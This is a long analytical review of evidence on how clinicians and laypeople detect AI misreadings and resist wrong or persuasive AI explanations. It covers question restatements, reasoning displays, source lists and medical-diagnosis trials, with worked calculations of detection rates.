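The worry that approval will become a reflex is harder to assess. If a tool reads 49 questions out of 50 correctly, a clinician who has to approve every reading will approve 49 correct ones for each misreading she could catch, and she will probably stop reading the line long before she has approved that many. None of these three trials could reveal such a habit. Solomon's participants needed only 10 to 15 minutes, and the other two trials used single sessions of little more than an hour. The AI was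 also wrong in a third of Solomon's cases and half of Qazi's, so staying alert was useful much more often than it would be in a clinic. Even automatic approval may leave a record that the clinician accepted the reading, which could count against her if the patient comes to harm.

Developers can reduce this risk by asking for a response only when there is a good reason to. Trip's proposal partly does this, since AskTrip would accept well-formed questions without a restatement. But whether a question is well formed is a poor guide to whether it is ambiguous. "B12 186 metformin oral replacement", Trip's own example of how a busy doctor types, is not a sentence but has one obvious meaning. The achondroplasia question is ambiguous, but AskTrip would accept it directly because it is a complete, grammatical sentence. A better test might be to search on each plausible reading and ask the clinician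 to choose only if the searches return different documents. The clinician who asked about achondroplasia would then have to choose, while most doctors with a plain question about a dose would get an answer without interruption.

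## Whether people notice a wrong reading when it is shown

A restatement or a request for confirmation stops a misreading only if the clinician notices that the reading is wrong. She can miss the error even though she knows what she meant, because people skim and a restatement that leaves out one detail can look right at a glance. The closest evidence on how often people notice comes from tools for querying databases.

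### Database queries explained in plain language

Many databases accept questions only in SQL, a query language. A language model can translate an ordinary question into SQL, and some tools then show the user an explanation of the query in plain language, which is an interpretation display. Suppose a hospital manager asks how many patients over 65 had a stroke last year, and the tool leaves out the year. She may not be able to read SQL, but she can see the omission if the explanation reads "Count the patients over 65 who had a stroke".

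Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared three aids for finding and repairing wrong queries. Their 26 participants came from a US university campus, and nine had little or no experience of SQL. Participants had 45 minutes each to correct as many wrong queries as possible, and got through 22 on average. One aid, modelled on a tool called DIY, split the query into short steps, explained each step in plain language and showed its result. Another drew the query as a diagram, and the third was a chatbot that took corrections in conversation. For some queries, participants had no aid and had to inspect the results and edit the SQL themselves.

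| Aid | Queries corrected | Average time for a corrected query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On these figures, a plain-language explanation made people no better at correcting a wrong query. But the study had only about 140 tasks for each aid, so it could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten points.

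The way Ning and colleagues sorted the tasks may also have hidden a benefit of the aid. They counted a task as unaided if the participant ignored the aid and edited the SQL directly. Participants who knew SQL well did this about half the time, so their tasks were overrepresented in the unaided group, which probably raised that group's score.

The study also measured repair more than detection. Every query was wrong, so participants could not raise a false alarm by objecting to a correct one. Ning and colleagues discarded the queries that participants skipped without changing, which were less than 10% of the data. Some of those participants may have thought the query was right, and a study of detection would have to count them.

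In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said the step-by-step explanation helped them find the wrong part of a query, but half said it didn't help them repair it. They could replace a wrong item with another from a menu, but they couldn't add anything. If the tool had dropped the year from the manager's question, she would have seen the problem but still had to write the missing SQL herself. People can therefore notice errors often and still repair few of them.

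Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, removed this obstacle by letting users edit the explanation itself. The manager could add "last year" to the sentence, and the tool would rewrite the query. They report that this design outperformed several leading systems on standard datasets and in a study with 24 users. The gain supports making the restatement editable, but it could come from errors being easier to fix as well as easier to notice.

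Errors that affect only one part of a query may be easier to handle. Ning and colleagues report that participants did best on these, correcting 61% of errors in a value, such as an age limit of 56 instead of 65. But another table in the same paper gives an average of 33% for this type of error, so the finding is uncertain.

The participants also worked on questions from a standard test set, on subjects such as football and colleges, so they could compare the explanation only with the written question. A clinician who asked the question herself also knows what she meant but didn't write, so she could notice misreadings that these participants could not.

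### Errors planted in reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured missed errors and false alarms separately. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's answers to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles or factual questions. Each participant saw answers in six formats. The researchers planted a single error in some answers, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. Participants then picked the step that contained the error, or said that there was no error or that they couldn't tell.

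| Format | Participants who liked it best | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Simple steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Steps from the majority of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

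Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check answers better when they read simple steps. Simple steps have a large advantage over plans. With subproblems, readers caught real errors almost as well as with simple steps, but they also saw errors in about one in five correct answers.

The mismatch between the format people preferred and the one that helped them is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Of the 50 participants, 13 (26%) preferred plans and 11 (22%) preferred simple steps, a difference of only two people. The investigators also asked which format made errors easiest to detect. Simple steps got 16 votes, more than any other format, so many participants judged correctly what had helped them.

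The error rates are rough as well. Each participant judged only one answer per format for errors, so each format has at most 50 judgements, divided between flawed and correct answers. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The formats also contained different errors. In the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblems and the templates, so the 95.5% for simple steps comes entirely from arithmetic and logic.

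Even so, the 95.5% figure is encouraging for interpretation displays. Participants had everything they needed to check the steps of an arithmetic problem, just as a clinician has everything she needs to check a restatement of her own question, and they found nearly all the errors when the layout was simple. But they knew there might be errors and were looking for them, and they had no patient waiting, so clinicians would probably find a smaller share in practice.

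Layout mattered even for readers with the necessary knowledge. When an answer began with a plan, they located only 57.1% of the errors. Perhaps they had to keep the plan in mind while they checked its execution, and lost track of one or the other. Readers of AskTrip's transparency page also have to keep one part in mind while checking another, because the elements of the question and the search terms appear in separate steps.

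### Missing details

When an AI leaves out a detail, the reader has nothing on the screen to object to. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that readers often overlook such omissions. They recruited 800 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed each person one case, made up of a picture with a short text about a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the investigators had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

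Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last column of the table shows the share of cases in which a participant missed the error and rated their agreement or trust 5 or higher.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Error missed, high agreement or trust |
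|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (false alarms) | 4.21 | Not applicable |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 13.0% |

A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but she has to work out for herself that a step is missing. The 39.4% figure also overstates how well people recognised omissions, because 15.5% reported errors when the reasoning had none.

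When participants missed an error, they agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 against 4.21). Those who reported an error averaged 3.30. The difference may arise because people who agree with a verdict read the reasoning less critically, or because finding an error lowers their opinion of the verdict. Park and colleagues accept that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

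Clinicians may be more likely to miss a wrong reading when the answer matches what they already planned to do. For example, a doctor might ask about a blood thinner for a patient on dialysis, and the tool's restatement of her question might leave out "dialysis". If she already means to prescribe the drug and the tool recommends it, she has little reason to look back at the restatement and notice the omission.

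The doctor would still have an easier task than Park's participants. They had to decide which steps somebody else's moral argument needed, and the investigators concede that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. She would only have to remember a word she typed a minute earlier. She should therefore notice omissions more than 39.4% of the time, but the experiment can't show how much more often.

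Confident wording may also discourage readers from checking. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". These rates include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real errors.

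The wording of the question may also affect which errors a checker notices. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task and found that they also had the most trouble with omissions. The models detected 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when the prompt listed the possible types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt that focused on omissions raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. A search tool could similarly ask clinicians "Have I left anything out?" instead of "Is this right?", but Park and colleagues did not test different questions on people.

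### What people read when they have a choice

In all these experiments, people looked for errors because the investigators had asked them to. A clinician can ignore a display, and opening a panel takes time, as following a citation does.

The database study measured how often people used optional aids. Participants who knew SQL well used the step-by-step explanation for 53% of the queries that offered it, the diagram for 43% and the chatbot for 41%. Novices used the explanation for 86%, the diagram for 88% and the chatbot for 38%. One experienced participant called the explanation redundant because "most errors can be found at first glance". Participants had 45 minutes, no other work and only wrong queries to fix, so rates in a clinical search tool would probably be much lower.

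Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched twelve American clinicians think aloud as they worked through two hospital cases with a language model. The clinicians chose for themselves what to read. One case involved choosing an antibiotic for a woman with transplanted lungs, pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy. In 70% of the encounters, the clinicians scanned the model's response for a drug name, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable. They rarely read the reasoning in full. The percentage covers at most 24 encounters, since each clinician had two cases.

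One participant had already stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud when he asked the model about the vancomycin dose for a patient with kidney disease. He scrolled through several paragraphs, stopped at the dose and went back to the case. He said he was looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". He would probably have missed a restatement of his question in the opening paragraph.

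Five of the twelve clinicians followed a different procedure for part of the session. They wrote a note to a specialist, with a summary of the patient and a question, and gave it to the model. Afterwards they checked whether the model had correctly interpreted the main problem and the constraints they had described. One objected to the order of the model's steps and said that giving the patient oxygen should have come first. Writing the note may have helped because it gave the clinicians a full statement of what they meant to compare with the response.

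This is the closest that Rahdari and colleagues come to testing interpretation displays. But they did not plant any misreadings, or count how many misreadings the clinicians noticed. The clinicians who wrote notes were also different people from the seven who used the model freely, so the procedure may not explain all of the change in behaviour.

The investigators also asked clinicians to comment on mock-ups of other displays. The clinicians liked tables, cards and scores that showed all the factors at once, and diagrams that showed why the tool had ruled options out. They disliked anything they had to open, zoom or adjust. One said, "I lose the big picture once I have to start opening things." By that standard, a separate nine-step page is a poor place to show a misreading that a busy clinician needs to see.

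A tool could instead put its reading of the question in the part of the answer that clinicians look for. The doctor with the dialysis patient might skip a line headed "Population" and go straight to the dose. If the dose were given as "5 mg twice daily for adults who are not on dialysis", she would probably notice the mismatch. This would work only if the tool can identify which patients its sources cover, and the approach would need testing.

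### Long reasoning

Reasoning displays demand even more attention because they can be too long to read during an appointment. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for one small model working on mathematical questions.

Even people who choose to read a model's reasoning find it hard to use. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom inspected the reasoning at least sometimes. Participants complained that it was long and repetitive, and four could not trace conclusions back to their premises. Participants also differed in how they inspected it, with one starting from the plan, another looking for key assumptions, and a third taking repetition as a sign of trouble.

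Summaries of a model's reasoning are easier to read than the full reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people recruited online to rate reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. Readers of the full reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 rated the mental demand at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for readers of summaries. The summaries also scored higher for how well people understood them, at 4.55 against 3.46.

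Bhambri and colleagues collected only ratings, and a pleasant summary can leave out an error, much as the rewritten reasoning in the hiring task left out the AI's doubts.

Interactive diagrams can shorten the text without discarding it. Felder and colleagues gave 18 people two kinds of diagram that showed summaries and opened the original text on request. With either kind, participants understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort than when they read the raw text. This seems to conflict with what Rahdari's clinicians said about opening and zooming, but the tasks differed. Felder's participants were asked to study the reasoning, while the clinicians had a patient to treat and wanted one fact. Such diagrams may suit a hospital librarian auditing twenty answers better than a doctor who has four minutes.

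### How much confidence a check can justify

None of these studies reports how often clinicians notice an error when they check a tool's reading of their own questions. A calculation can still show how much such a check would help at different detection rates. All the values in the example below are invented.

Suppose a tool misreads 8% of questions, and a clinician who reads its restatements notices half of the misreadings and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct restatements. In 1,000 questions, the tool would misread 80. If she checked every restatement, she would notice 40 of the misreadings, miss 40, and object to 46 of the 920 correct restatements.

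She has therefore accepted 914 restatements, and 40 of them are wrong. When she looks and finds nothing, the chance of a misreading falls from 8% to 4.4%. If m is the share of questions misread, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the remaining chance is:

m(1 − d) ÷ [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

The next table shows the result for other detection rates. The omissions row uses the same 8%, with the rates at which Park's participants reported missing steps (39.4%) and raised false alarms (15.5%).

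| Detection rate | Chance of a misreading after a check that finds nothing | Justified rise in confidence in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.4 points |
| 39.4% (omissions in Park's study) | 5.9% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 4.4% | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 0.9% | 7.1 points |

At a detection rate of 10%, the check is almost worthless, but it may feel as reassuring as one at 90%. Nothing alerts the clinician when she misses a wrong reading, so she has no direct way to learn which row applies to her. If reading a restatement makes her ten points more confident, she has gained false confidence in every row.

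She also has to separate her confidence in the reading from her confidence in the answer. Suppose the tool answers 10% of correctly read questions wrongly, and its answers to misread questions are never right for her purpose. Before she checks the reading, the answer has an 82.8% chance of being right (92% × 90%). After a check that catches 50% of misreadings, the chance is 86.1%. About one answer in seven is still wrong, and most of those errors are on questions the tool read correctly.

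In the main example, the clinician objects to 86 restatements, but only 40 of them are misreadings, so an objection is weaker evidence of a misreading than it may seem. These false alarms aren't a serious problem for an interpretation display, because a clinician who objects to a correct restatement rewords her question, loses a few seconds and gets much the same answer. A false alarm about the system's reasoning can do more harm, because she may reject a correct recommendation.

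### Misreadings caught per 1,000 questions

These figures assume that the clinician reads every restatement. In practice, the number of misreadings she catches also depends on how often she looks:

misreadings caught = number of questions × share misread × share of displays read × detection rate

Suppose she opens an optional panel for 5% of questions, reads a one-line restatement above the answer for 60%, and reads a required confirmation for 90%, clicking through the rest without reading them. These percentages are also invented. As before, the AI misreads 8% of questions, and she notices 50% of the wrong readings she looks at and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

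| Display | Times read | Misreadings caught | Misreadings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional panel | 50 | 2 | 78 | 2 |
| One-line restatement | 600 | 24 | 56 | 28 |
| Required confirmation | 900 | 36 | 44 | 41 |

Even if the panel were so detailed that everyone who opened it noticed every misreading, they would catch only four, far fewer than with the restatement. A developer who wants to stop misreadings would therefore gain more by putting a short restatement where people will see it than by adding detail to a panel they seldom open.

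The time needed to catch one misreading differs just as much. With these values, clinicians have to read a display 25 times to catch one, whichever design the tool uses. That takes about two minutes at five seconds per restatement, but 50 minutes at two minutes per visit to a nine-step panel.

Clinicians may catch more misreadings with the panel than the table suggests. The calculation uses the same opening rate for misread and correctly read questions, but an odd answer might prompt a clinician to open the panel. If she opened it for 30% of the misread questions, she would catch 12 misreadings instead of 2. She would still miss the ones that produce a plausible answer, which are the most dangerous because she has no other warning.

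Required confirmation could also do worse, because its detection rate would fall if clinicians began approving readings by reflex. The table uses the same detection rate for confirmation and the restatement, but confirmation catches more misreadings only if its rate stays above 33%. At 20%, it would catch about 14 misreadings, ten fewer than the restatement, which clinicians could ignore.

Required confirmation is harder to justify when the tool is more accurate. If the tool misread only 2% of questions and the other values stayed the same, required confirmation would catch 9 misreadings per 1,000 questions and produce 44 false alarms, so about five of every six objections would be mistaken.

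## Whether clinical training protects against a persuasive explanation

Checking a tool's reasons takes medical knowledge, so clinical training should help most when the tool shows its reasoning. The FDA's exemption for decision software depends on this assumption. Experiments with clinicians have produced conflicting results, and the most reassuring result may be largely due to how the investigators counted errors.

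### Moles and rashes

A team led by Xuhai "Orson" Xu at Columbia University conducted the largest comparison of clinicians with other users. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics. The numbers below come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

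In the study, 623 laypeople each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas. The AI was right about ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, mostly eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of these photographs.

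Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the explanations. The investigators gave it another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to justify that diagnosis in short bullet points. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first.

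The table shows how many percentage points participants gained or lost when they saw the AI's advice after answering on their own.

| Display | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
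| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The written explanations swayed laypeople the most, toward both right and wrong answers. In one case, the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well have been true, but asymmetry, a standard warning sign of melanoma, also occurs in some harmless moles. A layperson who checked the photograph could have seen the asymmetry and become surer of the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones.

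Laypeople were also poor judges of which explanations to trust. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text still raised laypeople's accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps did and 9 points more than similar photographs did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

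For laypeople, adding a written explanation to the AI's diagnosis added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula used for Khanna's students, the explanation would help laypeople overall if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. With the AI right 83% of the time, the explanation gave them an extra 2.9 points overall, which could be due to chance.

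That average combines different results for harmless moles and melanomas. Across all four displays, AI advice raised laypeople's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain well within chance. The advice prevented many false alarms but did not help people recognise cancer.

These results also concern clinicians, because patients bring such answers to appointments. Columbia DBMI points out that a doctor may then have to make the diagnosis and talk the patient out of a wrong one.

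### Doctors with few right answers to lose

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protects physicians from such advice. In their view, physicians test an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form a belief.

The physicians' low scores make it hard to tell whether clinical training protected them. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. If a doctor mistakes the rash of Lyme disease for ringworm, then changes her answer to pityriasis rosea because the AI wrongly suggests it, her score stays the same because both answers are wrong. The laypeople had only two answers to choose from and were right about 70% of the time, so following wrong advice usually meant giving up a correct answer.

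Accuracy had little room to fall on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Each physician saw about two and a half of them, so if half of the 153 physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, they made roughly 190 judgements on such photographs. At 11.5% accuracy, about 22 of their first answers would have been right, or five or six for each display. Even if wrong advice had overturned several of these, the drop could easily have gone undetected.

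When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw a written explanation did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. This result does not rule out that explanations harm physicians more than laypeople, who did 6.5 points worse with them.

The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. They were much more willing to list its suggestion second or third, and their three diagnoses included the right one in about 60% of cases, up from 16%. Listing an AI's suggestion second is a reasonable precaution when a rash could have several causes. But a doctor who distrusts all advice will also resist wrong advice, so resisting it doesn't by itself show that a doctor can tell good advice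 from bad.

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the diagnosis alone. This is true of their first diagnosis, where they scored 8.1 points higher with the diagnosis alone than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. When any of their three diagnoses could count as correct, they did best with the heat map. They did worst with written explanations on both measures, so the study gives no sign that the explanations helped these physicians find the right answer.

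Written explanations may also have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. Physicians who saw them became 3.5 points more confident, a larger rise than with any other display. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. But the correlation seems to compare physicians with one another, so it may show only that the more accurate physicians were also more confident. It doesn't establish that a physician felt less sure on the cases she got wrong.

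In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues had 116 participants from several countries use an AI that marked the features dermatologists look for. Its explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, but did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

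### The same photographs for medical students

The laypeople and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them directly can't separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

The investigators classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics, the investigators found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

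However, the measure counts ignorance as deference. A physician who never looked at the AI's advice and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of failing on all of the two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. If she did, the investigators would class her as deferential. Better-informed participants are less likely to fall into this group even if they are just as easily swayed. The definition also partly explains the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with.

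The evidence on seniority is also less consistent than the publicity suggests. Columbia DBMI writes that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but people with more than 20 years did not differ clearly from the one-to-three-year group. Knowledge of skin disease may matter more than years in practice.

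Despite these flaws, the comparison suggests that training offers some protection. The result from the medical students in Wuhan is consistent with this, since wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came with an explanation. But they were also right more often before they saw the AI's advice, so harm was easier to detect among them than among Xu's physicians.

### Biased models and hospital clinicians

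Wrong advice has made fully trained clinicians less accurate on cases they could usually diagnose. The main evidence is the experiment with deliberately biased models that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

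Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points when it gave only its ratings and by 4.4 points when it added a heat map. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heat maps recovered only about two of those points. CLP Magazine reports that each clinician also recommended treatment based on the diagnosis, so mistakes could also have affected the patient's care.

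One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. On an elderly patient's X-ray, its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Any hospital physician knows that pneumonia is a lung disease, so a lack of medical knowledge can hardly explain why some still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour says the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Those who made the diagnosis may have thought the colours outside the lungs were noise, or not known that they showed what the model had relied on.

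Medical training doesn't teach people to interpret a heat map. Clinicians wouldn't need special training to understand a sentence such as "I rated pneumonia as likely because the patient's bones look old." It might also persuade them, because pneumonia is more common in old age. Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps rather than written explanations, so their result is weak evidence about whether clinicians can resist a well-written argument.

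Training in the use of AI doesn't guarantee protection either. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors in GPT-4o's advice lowered the scores of physicians with such training by 14 points. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. The trial can't rule this out, because it compared wrong AI advice only with right AI advice. Physicians given the same errors in a textbook or a colleague's note might have done just as badly.

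Their reply concerns wrong advice in general, so it doesn't show whether an explanation adds to the harm. Testing this requires keeping the wrong advice the same and varying only the explanation, as Xu and Khanna did. Xu's laypeople lost 14.6 points from wrong advice alone, and written explanations increased that loss by less than half. Most of the harm therefore came from the wrong answer, as it did among Khanna's students.

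### Dermatology and radiology compared

Radiologists in Spitzer's trial did better with step-by-step explanations than with a diagnosis alone, while physicians in Xu's trial, if anything, did worse with text. The trials differed in several ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 primary care physicians, 6 years' experience on average | 101 radiologists, 13.6 years' experience on average |
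| Cases | A photograph with no history | A short description with one or two scans |
| Accuracy of the AI | About 79% | 75% for the bare diagnosis, 80% with steps |
| Explanation | Brief bullet points that justify another model's diagnosis | Step-by-step text from the model that made the diagnosis |
| Own answer before the advice | Yes, for the results compared here | None recorded |
| Accuracy with text, compared with the diagnosis alone | 8.1 points lower (20.7 lower to 4.4 higher) | 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2 higher) |

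Chance may account for part of the disagreement between the trials, because a true benefit of two or three points would fit both confidence intervals. But the estimates are about 15 points apart, so a real difference is likely enough to be worth explaining.

The AI was right about equally often in both trials, so the accuracy of its advice is the easiest explanation to set aside. Accuracy can matter a great deal elsewhere, though. In an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, primary care physicians used one of two AI tools to diagnose skin disease. The gap between their results on light and dark skin narrowed with the tool that was 84% accurate and widened with the one that was 47% accurate.

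The order of presentation is harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues assigned it at random and found that it made no significant difference to the accuracy of laypeople's or physicians' final answers. Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall scores. But the order may affect how persuasive text is. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. The measure is crude, but this comparison is fairer than the one between students and physicians because random assignment should have made knowledge similar in the two groups.

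Xu stresses this result in Columbia DBMI's article, and according to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The preprint's adjusted analysis is less certain, with a difference of 12.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 28.6 higher. For physicians who saw only the diagnosis, the order made practically no difference. The study was too small to establish that text is more persuasive when it comes first, but if it is, doctors would do well to form their own view before reading an explanation.

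The effect, if it exists, could help explain the radiology result. Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from 101 radiologists, one per radiologist for each of the 20 cases, so they did not record a separate answer before the advice. Radiologists who had not yet committed to a diagnosis may have been more open to GPT-4's explanations, and agreeing with GPT-4 usually raised their scores. Xu's physicians typed three diagnoses before they saw any text. Comparing the displays only among Xu's physicians who saw the AI first would match the radiology trial better.

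Neither trial can separate the effect of the explanation's form from the effect of the task. Each assigned its displays at random, so each fairly tests its own kind of text, but neither tested the other's. Spitzer's step-by-step explanations could connect the patient's history with the scan and show why one diagnosis fitted better than another. Xu's bullet points were based only on a photograph, which the physician could already see. Xu's instructions also told GPT-4V to be as brief as possible, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Either difference could explain why one kind of text helped and the other did not.

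This comparison can't separate seniority from specialty. The radiologists had more than twice as much experience on average and interpret scans daily, whereas Xu's physicians were judging skin conditions outside their own specialties. If expertise protects people from wrong explanations, the radiologists should have been more resistant. They still gave GPT-4's diagnosis about 30% of the time when it was wrong, whether or not they saw the steps. It is unclear which group resisted wrong advice better, because the change in accuracy for Xu's physicians doesn't show how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

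Xu's team could answer more of this question with the data it already has. Among the physicians who answered first, it could look separately at cases in which the first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, as Khanna and colleagues did, though so few first answers were right that the result would be imprecise. It could also count how often these physicians replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. That analysis would include far more cases and would show whether the physicians had resisted the AI's errors or simply had few right answers to abandon.

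## Source lists, reasons for choosing sources and confidence labels

The same model writes the answer and the explanation, so a wrong answer can come with reasons that fit it. But other people wrote the cited documents, and a clinician can open them and compare them with the answer. Reference lists often appear with confidence labels and reasons for choosing the sources, but each of the three allows a different check.

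The table uses the earlier example of a clinician who asked whether a blood thinner prevents strokes in a patient on dialysis. The tool has again dropped the word "dialysis". The displays are invented examples.

| Display | Example | What she can check | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | Three large trials of blood thinners | Whether the trials exist, support the claim and enrolled patients like hers | Relevant papers that the tool missed or dropped |
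| Source-selection explanation | "Dropped a study of dialysis patients, because the question concerns adults with atrial fibrillation" | Whether the reason fits her question and makes sense scientifically | Papers that the search never found |
| Confidence label | "Evidence: strong" | Whether the label fits the rest of the answer | Which question the rating applies to |

Here the reason for dropping the study reveals the misreading at once, because it restates the question without "dialysis". The source list reveals it only if she checks who took part in the trials. The confidence label would probably reassure her, since the evidence is strong for the question the tool answered.

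### Sources beside wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice general-knowledge questions each, along with advice from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

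| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But clinical tools usually give both sources and explanations, and participants who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as those who saw neither. Adding an explanation to sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By the break-even formula used earlier, adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time.

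When Theta was wrong, sources also made participants more confident in their final answers (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 with neither), even though about two-thirds of those who had sources still chose the wrong answer.

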